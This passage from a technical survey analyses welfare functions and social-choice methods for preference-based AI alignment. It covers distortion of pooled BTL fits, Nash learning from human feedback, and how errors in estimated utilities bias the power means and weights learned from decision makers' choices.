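For large λ, this is about λ/2. The worst case for a pooled BTL fit lies between about λ and D², where D² is of order λ². The table gives the values computed from the formulas.

| Choice consistency λ | Limit for any rule (D) | Pooled BTL, worst case at least | Pooled BTL, worst case at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 2.75 |
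| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Persons 1 and 3 in the running example have a range of 3 logits, which corresponds to the second row. A pooled fit could then choose an option with half the average utility of the best option.

An example with λ = 3 and a long list of options shows why every rule has this limit. One special option is worth 1 to 14% of people and 0 to everyone else. Each of the other options is worth 0 to that 14% and 0.1 to everyone else. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a rule can find the special option only by luck. The special option has an average utility of 0.141 and the others have 0.086, a ratio of 1.64. Replacing 0.1 with smaller and smaller numbers brings the ratio up to 1.66.

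*Maximal lotteries*, introduced in the previous section as von Neumann winners, reach the limit exactly. No alternative beats such a lottery on average. Researchers who train language models this way call the method *Nash learning from human feedback*. The proof that maximal lotteries reach the limit takes three steps.

1. Let ℓ be the average slope of the logistic curve between gaps of 0 and λ. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of 0 and falls as the gap widens, so ℓ is less than 1/4. For one person with utilities u and v for two options, the chance of choosing the first, minus one half, is then at most λ(u/4 − ℓv).
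2. This limit is linear in u and v, so it still holds when we replace the chance with the pooled win rate and the utilities with their averages.
3. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best option. Its average utility divided by 4 is therefore at least ℓ times the best average, which makes the ratio at most 1/(4ℓ). This equals D.

The square appears because the proof for Borda count has to use the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with the typical option in the survey and once to compare the best option with it.

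The choice of questions can greatly increase the loss from a pooled fit. Suppose λ is 5 and there are three responses, P, Q and R. For 97% of people, R is worth 1, P is worth 0.2 and Q is worth 0. For the other 3%, Q is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. R is the best response, but training usually keeps a language model close to its earlier behaviour, so if the model hardly ever gave R before, the choice is effectively between P and Q. Q beats R slightly more often than P does (3.6% against 3.2%). If 99.9% of the questions about P or Q compare them with R, the pooled fit ranks Q above P, although P's average utility is 0.19 and Q's is 0.03. Gölz and colleagues show that when training must keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, the loss can grow exponentially with λ, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. They also note that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models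 from users' comparisons, uses a pooled BTL fit and asks more often about new and highly ranked models.

These ratios depend on where the zero point of the utility scale is set. If every utility in the 14% example were higher by 1, the welfare loss from the same choice would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.64 to 1.05.

Real losses may also be well below the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. Nash learning, which gives everyone the same lottery, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. Their method, which can give different lotteries to people in different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It requires only one answer from each person, along with a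 record of which groups they belong to. The number of answers required rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the survey must be about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 10%. The paper also proves that distortion approaches 1 in any group whose members share a favourite, provided the method is free to choose it.

### When one answer each is enough

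*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. In its model, each option has d known features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The squares of each person's weights add up to 1. Each question offers two options that differ in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. In the main case, people always choose the option they prefer.

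1. Take a person with weights w. They choose the first option whenever the difference in features, q, points to w's side, which is true of exactly half of all directions. Those directions are symmetric around w, so their average points along w.
2. Record q if the person chooses the first option and zero if they choose the second. Averaged over all possible questions, this gives c × w. The number c depends only on d, because everyone's weights have the same length.
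3. Averaging over people, with one question each, therefore gives c times the average weights. Dividing by c gives the average weights, and applying these to an option's features gives its average utility.

Estimating the average weights of d features to within ε with probability 1 − δ requires a number of people of the order of (d/ε²) × log(1/δ). With seven features, as in the food charity's models, a typical error of 0.1 requires about 2,000 people, and an error of 0.05 about 8,000. An error of 0.1 is moderate, since the utility of an option whose feature vector has length 1 can range from −1 to 1. Language models often represent a text with thousands of numbers, and with 4,000 features, an error of 0.1 would require about 1.3 million people.

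### Spread needs a second answer

One answer per person can't show how unequally utility is distributed. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has weights −w. Every question then splits 50–50, whatever w is. Every option has an average utility of zero, but people disagree strongly about some options and hardly at all about others, and it is impossible to tell from the answers which are which.

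Siththaranjan and colleagues do estimate a spread from pooled answers, by fitting a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. They tested the method on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the fitted model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in utility with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The method therefore detected the raters' different standards. But it assumes that utilities for different responses vary independently. In the population with opposite weights, any spread would fit equally well as long as the averages were equal.

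Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person to different questions are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. They describe the distribution by its *moments*. The first is the average, the second gives the spread, and higher moments give finer detail. The table shows how the number of people needed grows, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors.

| What we estimate | Answers per person | People needed |
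|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | d/ε² |
| Second moment | 2 | d/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 4 | d²/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 2 | (d + 1)¹⁴/ε² |

Two answers per person are therefore practical for measures based on the average and the spread, such as average utility minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. Even for these measures, halving the error bound takes 16 times as many people.

Estimating Nash welfare takes more moments. If all the utilities lie between 1 and 4, as in the running example, two moments determine an option's Nash welfare to within about 4%. A leads B by only 0.8%, so we would need four moments to be sure of separating them, even with no sampling error. With seven features and two answers per person, the last row of the table gives a required sample of about 4 trillion people before dividing by ε². These are upper bounds, and a better method might need far fewer people,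 but for now it is much safer to ask each person four questions.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Noise doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Ge and colleagues extend their result to people who answer as the BTL model assumes, which changes only the constant c. But with seven features, and questions in which the widest possible gap is 1 logit, this raises the number of people needed from 2,000 to about 41,000.

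The structure of the utilities and the freedom to choose questions are what matter. Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities between 0 and 1 for a fixed list of unrelated options. Ge and colleagues assume that the same few weights determine every choice, so answers about other options help measure the gap between X and Y.

For example, suppose X has more of one feature than Y but is otherwise the same. One third of people have a weight of 0.9 on that feature, and two thirds have a weight of −0.29. Since everyone's weights have length 1, the weight on a second feature must be 0.44 in size for the first group and 0.96 for the second. Suppose half of each group like the second feature and half dislike it. With a consistency of 10/3, the gaps between X and Y are 3 and 0.98 logits, and answers split 50–50 as before. But if we offer an option that has more of both features, in equal amounts, 58%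 choose it. Only 42% do in the mirror-image population, where Y has the higher average, so the extra question identifies the better option.

This depends on the assumption that people who care little about the first feature care a lot about the second. If the two thirds had a weight of −0.29 on the first feature and cared about nothing else, their weight vectors would be shorter, and the method could get the average wrong. When answers are noiseless, multiplying all of someone's weights by ten doesn't change their answers, so the assumption of equal length determines how different people's utilities are compared, much as rescaling everyone's utilities to the same spread would. Ge and colleagues identify average utility on a scale that counts everyone equally, whereas Gölz and colleagues allow some people to have much more at stake than others.

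The questions also have to cover every direction. If we could ask only about X and Y, the two populations would again be indistinguishable. For language models, we would have to produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Ge and colleagues leave open the case where the questions are restricted.

Anyone collecting such data can at least store an anonymous code with each answer to link each person's answers. This makes it possible to estimate the spread without recording names. Gölz and colleagues' limit also weakens once people give two or more linked answers. It then covers only rules that seldom choose an option that loses to every other option head-to-head. Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules, so collecting linked answers won't improve the worst case if the analyst keeps using either one.

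## Learning a welfare function from estimated utilities

So far, the analyst has chosen the welfare function. Pardeshi and colleagues instead infer it from a decision maker's past choices. Their example is US health officials' decisions on schools, masks and lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped some people and hurt others. If the officials were trying to maximise a welfare function, we can learn something about that function from their decisions. We could then use it to understand their idea of fairness, or to imitate their decisions elsewhere.

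The method assumes a weighted power mean, so the unknowns are the power p and, unless we assume everyone counts equally, the n people's weights.

### What a decision reveals

In the first of two tasks, the decision maker scores the welfare of each option. Suppose everyone in the running example counts equally. Option A's score rises steadily from 1 to 4 as p goes from minus infinity to infinity, so a decision maker who scores A at 2.52 must have a p of 0. We can't learn anything about p from a score for B, because B is worth 2.5 to everyone.

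Policy makers rarely state such numbers, so the second task uses only choices between two options. Someone who chooses A over B must have a p above −0.04, and someone who chooses B over C must have a p below 1.51. Choosing A over C reveals nothing about p, because A is at least as good as C for the best-off, the middle and the worst-off person. Choices between many different options narrow the range of possible values of p.

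### How many decisions it takes

The table shows how the required number of past decisions grows, leaving out constants. R is the highest possible utility times the range of utilities, and L is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest utility to the lowest.

| Evidence | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | R² | R² n log n |
| Choices without mistakes | log n | n log n |
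| Choices with a random share q of mistakes | log n / (1 − 2q)² | n log n / (1 − 2q)² |
| Choices with more mistakes when options are close | Λ²L² | Λ²L² n log n |

The rows measure accuracy differently (by squared error, by wrong predictions and by the fit of predicted probabilities), so they aren't directly comparable.

The log n in the second row comes from counting how many patterns of choices a power mean can produce.

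1. Fix the weights and take m pairs of options. As p rises from minus infinity to infinity, the better option in each pair can change at most 2n − 1 times.
2. The m pairs therefore produce at most (2n − 1)m + 1 different patterns of choices.
3. There are 2ᵐ conceivable patterns, which is more than this once m reaches about 2(log₂ n + 1). Beyond that point, power means can't fit every pattern, so a p that fits enough past choices will probably predict new ones too.

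For the 18 people in the food-charity data, that limit is about 10 pairs if we know the weights. The corresponding limit with unknown weights is about 608. No proof could remove the growth with n, because Pardeshi and colleagues also show that the limits are at least log₂ n + 1 and n − 1 respectively. (The paper prints these two the wrong way round.)

The constants in the bounds are again too pessimistic for planning. For choices made without mistakes, the bounds require about 4 million decisions if the weights are known, and about 300 million if they are unknown, to guarantee with 95% confidence an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

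The last two rows allow for mistakes by the decision maker. In the third row, every choice has the same chance q of being wrong. If q is a quarter, the required number of decisions is four times as large. The fourth row uses a BTL model for the decision maker, who prefers profile u to profile v with probability

1 / (1 + e^−Λ(log M(u) − log M(v))).

Λ is the decision maker's own choice consistency, which we estimate along with p and the weights. In the table, Λ instead denotes the largest value we allow. Under this model, close decisions are the least reliable, which seems more realistic.

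### Why the power is hard to find

Finding the best p is harder than proving that it exists. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six people in which the answer to which of two options is better changes five times as p rises. A search that moves p in small steps towards a better fit can get stuck between 3 and 4 when the best value is above 6. They therefore try 71 values of p from −3.5 to 3.5, fit the weights separately for each, and keep the best combination of p and weights.

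In the same example, slightly changing one of the two profiles reduces the number of reversals from five to three. An error in the utilities could have the same effect, and we would then draw the wrong conclusion for a range of values of p.

Negative values of p are also hard to estimate. The power mean changes little with p as it approaches the lowest utility, so very different values of p can fit the decisions almost equally well. For example, option A's score falls from 3 to 2 as p goes from 1 to −1, but only from 1.43 to 1.12 as p goes from −3 to −10.

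The simulations used the utilities that Lee and colleagues had fitted for the food charity. The researchers chose a p and a set of weights, calculated the welfare of each option, added noise, and tried to recover p and the weights. When the data were welfare scores and the true p was 2.72, the estimates approached the truth with more data and less noise. When the data were choices, the estimates of p varied more for a true value of −1.62 than for 1.62. This is unfortunate because the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out values above 1, and negative values give the most priority to the badly off.

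In a separate test on artificial utilities, noisy choices did little harm to predictions. On average, only 71% of the choices used for fitting were correct, but the fitted function predicted over 93% of noise-free choices when the weights were known.

In all these tests, noise affects only the decision maker's judgements. The simulated decision maker and the learner use exactly the same utilities, so the tests don't cover the case where the learner has only estimates, which Pardeshi and colleagues leave to future work.

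### Related work since then

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension to estimated utilities. In the closest follow-up, *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) choose each question based on earlier answers. Each answer roughly halves the range of possible powers, so they need about ten questions on average and never more than 25. They assume known weights and state each group's losses exactly in the question.

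When they applied the method to four older language models, the result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, a search that started from the average found that the models were roughly utilitarian, while one that started from the largest loss found that they gave more weight to the worst-off. Using estimated utilities would add another problem, because the method is designed to compare nearly tied options, where small errors in utility matter most. One misread answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range.

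*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies the reverse problem. It takes the welfare function as given and studies how to choose whose preferences to ask about next.

An earlier economics paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), does use estimated inputs. It infers welfare weights from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor households. It first uses a randomised trial to estimate how much each household gains, then finds the weights that best explain the programme's ranking of 6,642 households. The programme ranked indigenous households about 47% higher than others, but these households also gained much more, so the ranking implied a welfare weight about 12% lower for them.

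Errors in the estimated gains become errors in the weights, because the same ranking could have implied a higher weight if the estimated gains had been smaller. Björkegren and colleagues therefore resample the households repeatedly and re-estimate both the gains and the weights each time. The standard errors then better reflect the uncertainty in the gains, but this doesn't remove a bias that affects every resample.

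### A bound from near-ties

We can extend Pardeshi and colleagues' analysis of choices to estimated utilities, although this extension isn't in their paper. The argument uses the earlier result that if every estimated utility is within a factor e^η of its true value, so is every power mean of those utilities.

1. For any candidate p and weights, the errors change the logarithm of each option's welfare by at most η. The difference between two options therefore changes by at most 2η.
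2. The predicted choice can change only if the true difference was at most 2η. Let N be the largest probability of such a near-tie under any candidate. Using estimates then changes any candidate's error rate by at most N.
3. The learner picks the candidate that fits best with the estimated utilities. Suppose that, judged on those utilities, its error rate is within e of the best possible. Judged on the true utilities, its error rate is within e + 2N of the best, because we have to allow for N twice, once for the chosen candidate and once for the best one.

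More past decisions reduce e but don't change N. More answers from each person reduce N, because η is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

If we only want to imitate the decision maker using the same estimates, the error rate is within e + N of that of the best rule applied to true utilities. Understanding the decision maker is harder. *Minimax fast rates for discriminant analysis with errors in variables* (2012) draws the same distinction for classification in general, between finding the best rule for the true inputs and finding the best rule for the noisy ones.

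The bound requires utilities with limited percentage errors, such as Luce scores. Suppose the differences in log welfare between pairs of options have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 2N is about 6% if all utilities are accurate to within about 1%, and 32% if they are accurate to within 5%. With 20 questions per pair, errors of about 0.5 in logit scores are typical, and errors that large make the bound useless.

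Actual errors affect welfare judgements less in a large group, because they partly cancel. With a standard error of 0.5 and Nash welfare, errors would reverse about 10% of predicted choices in a group of 18 people and 3% in a group of 300. Errors cancel much less when p is very negative, because welfare then depends on the few worst-off people.

Opocher proves a similar result for policies that target people using a noisy measure of some trait, such as business skill. The loss has one part that shrinks as the trial grows and another, proportional to the error in the measure, that no method can avoid even with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't cover welfare functions, but it makes it unlikely that a better learning method could eliminate the near-tie term.

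### Why corrections for wrong answers don't fit

It may seem that we could treat errors in utilities as mistakes by the decision maker, since either can make a choice look wrong. For random mistakes at a known rate q, Pardeshi and colleagues use a correction that replaces the loss on each choice with

((1 − q) × loss with the recorded choice − q × loss with the opposite choice) / (1 − 2q).

On average, this equals the loss we would have calculated without mistakes, because every choice is equally likely to be wrong. Errors in the utilities, however, make close choices look wrong far more often than clear ones.

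Estimation errors can also make most correct choices look wrong in certain kinds of cases. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which wrong labels leave the best rule unchanged. In the simplest case, fewer than half the labels are wrong for each kind of input. Labels based on estimated utilities can violate this condition. Suppose that half of a large group has a fitted utility of 9 for option X and half has 1, while everyone has 4.8 for option Y. X has the higher average, 5 against 4.8. But very high estimates are more likely to be overestimates, so Y may well have the higher true average. A utilitarian who knows the true utilities would then usually choose Y in cases like this, and most of those correct choices would look like mistakes when judged by the fitted utilities.

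### How errors distort the power

To calculate the resulting bias in a simple case, suppose that the logarithms of people's true utilities are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance s². Let ρ = σ² / (σ² + s²), the weight on a person's own answers in the shrinkage formula.

1. Given an estimate û, the logarithm of the true utility is normal with mean ρ log û plus a constant. Its variance is the same for everyone.
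2. The expected value of uᵖ is therefore a constant times û^(ρp).
3. The decision maker compares options by their sums of uᵖ. In a large group, chance variation around the expected sums is roughly symmetric, so the rule that best predicts the choices from the estimates is a power mean with power ρp.

Even with unlimited past decisions, we would learn ρp instead of p. The table uses the variance of the nine logit scores in the running example (σ² = 1.27) and person 3's error variance for the gap between A and B.

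| Questions per pair | ρ | Learned power if p = 1 | Learned power if p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Errors therefore make every decision maker look more like a follower of Nash welfare. A utilitarian seems to care about inequality, and someone who gives strong priority to the badly off seems to give them weaker priority.

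The size of the bias depends on the assumptions. Suppose some options consistently divide people more than others. Equal errors then add about the same apparent inequality to every option, and this added inequality largely cancels when we learn from choices between options for a large group. It doesn't cancel when we learn from welfare scores, because we then match each score to the exaggerated inequality of a single option.

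### How errors distort the weights

Errors also distort the learned weights if we have measured some people's utilities more accurately than others'. Suppose the decision maker maximises a weighted average of utilities, we use logit scores as utilities, and people's utilities vary independently. If the errors are normally distributed, each person's learned weight is proportional to their true weight times their own ρ.

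Suppose a decision maker gives three people equal weights of 0.33. If persons 1 and 2 answer 20 questions per pair and person 3 answers five, the estimated weights are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.25. Person 3's weight comes out too low because we measured their utilities badly, which makes them a poor guide to the decisions. If person 3's preferences resembled someone else's, part of the missing weight would go to that person. An audit for bias against a group should therefore check whether the group gave fewer answers.

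### Scale errors that look like ethical views

The unknown offsets and units of people's scores can also distort the learned welfare function. Suppose the decision maker applies a power mean to the Luce scores people would have with a choice consistency of 1 and the correct offsets. We can then work out what a learner would conclude from scores on the wrong scale.

| Error in the scale | Learned power | Learned weights |
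|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consistency is λ, not 1 | p/λ | Unchanged |
| Person i's offset is too high by c | p | Person i's weight times e^(−pc), then rescaled |
| Person i's consistency is λᵢ, under Nash welfare | 0 | Person i's weight divided by λᵢ, then rescaled |

The first row holds because a consistency of λ raises every Luce score to the power λ, so we must divide p by λ to get the same sum. If everyone answers twice as consistently as we assume, we will estimate a p of −1 as −0.5. The estimated p predicts the same choices, so we can't detect the mistake from past decisions, however many we have. We can still learn whether p is positive, negative or zero.

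In the second row, raising a person's offset by c multiplies their Luce scores by e^c, and a lower weight cancels this. If person 3's offset is too high by 1 and the true weights are equal, person 3's learned weight is 0.16 when p is 1, which makes them look neglected, and 0.58 when p is −1, which makes them look favoured.

Wrong offsets therefore distort p if we assume equal weights, but not if we estimate the weights. However, estimating them requires more past decisions, and we can no longer read the weights as the importance the decision maker gives to each person. When people differ in consistency and p isn't zero, no single power fits exactly.

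Using logit scores as utilities causes a different problem, because their zero point is arbitrary. If we add 2.5 to everyone's utilities in the running example, the power p at which A and B tie moves from −0.04 to −1.24. Choosing A would then be consistent with p = −1, which the original scale rules out. Björkegren and colleagues note a related problem in their method. If the analyst wrongly treats utility as proportional to an outcome such as consumption, the estimated welfare weights partly reflect the curvature of the utility function.

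### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is for the decision maker to use the same estimates as the learner. If the charity's staff had seen the fitted utilities and relied on them, those utilities would be the correct inputs for learning the staff's welfare function, even if they were poor measures of what the stakeholders wanted. With older decisions, we seldom know what the decision maker believed. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the inferred values will differ from the real ones if the policy maker was wrong about who would benefit.

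Otherwise, we can measure people more than once. If we split each person's answers into two halves and fit each half separately, the correlation h between the two sets of log utilities tells us how reliable they are. The reliability of the full set is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

With 20 questions per pair, h would be about 0.70 in the example above, which gives the correct ρ of 0.82. Dividing the learned power by ρ then recovers p. This correction does not account for errors that both halves share, such as those from a misleading description of an option. Opocher makes the same point with a formula for the error after t measurements, b₀ + m₀/√t. More measurements reduce only the second term, not the bias b₀.

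We could also shrink the log utilities towards their mean before learning. The learner then finds the right p, since û^(ρp) equals (û^ρ)ᵖ. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) distinguishes classical errors, where the measurement scatters around the truth, from *Berkson* errors, where the truth scatters around the measurement. Shrinkage works because, when done correctly, it turns the classical errors in the raw estimates into Berkson errors. But if people gave different numbers of answers, shrinkage biases the weights the other way. For a utilitarian, someone who answered five questions per pair would seem about 20% more important than someone who answered 20.

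*Simulation-extrapolation* corrects the bias without needing a formula for it. We add extra noise to the utilities, relearn p at each noise level, and extend the trend back to zero noise. With 20 questions per pair and a true p of 1, the learned power is 0.82 with the original error variance, 0.70 with twice that variance and 0.61 with three times. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.98 at zero noise. With five questions per pair, the same procedure gives only 0.79, which is better than 0.54 but well short of 1. We also need to know the size of the original errors, which the BTL standard errors may understate.

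*Joint Bayesian fitting* estimates everything at once:

p(θ, w, p | answers, decisions) ∝ prior × P(answers | θ) × P(decisions | θ, w, p).

Here θ stands for everyone's logit scores and w for the weights. The method automatically gives less influence to badly measured utilities, and its range of plausible powers reflects their uncertainty. Unlike the simpler corrections, it handles unequal numbers of answers. It is probably the best choice for a group of 18 people, though it requires far more computation than fitting the utilities first.

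Its main danger is that the decisions also change the estimated utilities. If the decision maker chooses B over A, the model can fit this choice with either a low p or a lower utility of A for person 3. If the decision maker ignored person 3, the model could therefore underestimate how much person 3 loses under B. To prevent this, we can estimate the utilities from people's answers alone, draw many sets from their posterior distribution, and learn p from each set. But this brings back much of the bias towards Nash welfare if the draws don't account for what the decisions reveal about utilities. We should run both versions and check whether they disagree.

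None of these methods finds the missing offsets and units. A Bayesian model gives a definite range for them, but that range comes from the prior.

Methods that assume less about the shape of the utilities need much more data. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* cites a classic result that, when errors are normally distributed, the accuracy of an estimated distribution improves only with the logarithm of the sample size. The power-mean assumption reduces the amount of data needed because it leaves few unknowns to estimate.

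### Where to spend a survey budget

The number of past decisions is often fixed, so we can only use the budget to estimate utilities more accurately. If we can also ask the decision maker about new hypothetical cases, we have to divide the budget between those questions and the utility estimates. In the Indian cash-transfer trial, Opocher favours fewer rankers with a small budget, but finds that collecting as many rankings as possible is worthwhile with a large one. Ignoring business skill altogether was never best, even with a small budget.

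The near-tie bound suggests a similar approach here. While we have few decisions, e is larger than 2N, and adding new cases helps most. Once e is smaller than 2N, collecting more answers from each person helps more.

### Asking people for their welfare function

Instead of using past decisions, we could ask people how much priority the badly off should get. In the UK survey by Layard and Oparina, respondents rated the importance of each step up the life-satisfaction scale. Layard and Oparina assumed that importance falls as life satisfaction U rises, in proportion to U^(−α), which corresponds to a power mean with p = 1 − α. Their median estimate of α was 0.48 (standard error 0.013), so p is about 0.52.

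The small standard error does not reflect larger sources of uncertainty. The estimated α was slightly below zero among the fifth or so of respondents who said that the questions made no sense to them, and 0.61 among those who found the questions completely clear. Confused answers therefore probably push the overall p towards 1, whereas errors in utilities push it towards 0.

The estimate of p also depends on where utility is set to zero. The median importance was 83 for a step up from a life satisfaction of 3 and 49 for a step up from 9. If utility is zero at a life satisfaction of 0, these two medians alone give a p of 0.52. The same medians give 0.33 if a life satisfaction of 0 is worth 2 units of utility, and 0.73 if utility is zero at a life satisfaction of 2.

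Asking people about gambles changes the answer even more. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles over life satisfaction. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), apparently an earlier version of that study, reports that 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 according to the gambles, but over 50 according to the direct questions. The gambles imply a power mean with p between roughly −0.8 and −2.3. If the utilities in the running example were on the same scale, a welfare function based on the direct questions would rank A above B, while one based on the gambles would reverse that ranking.
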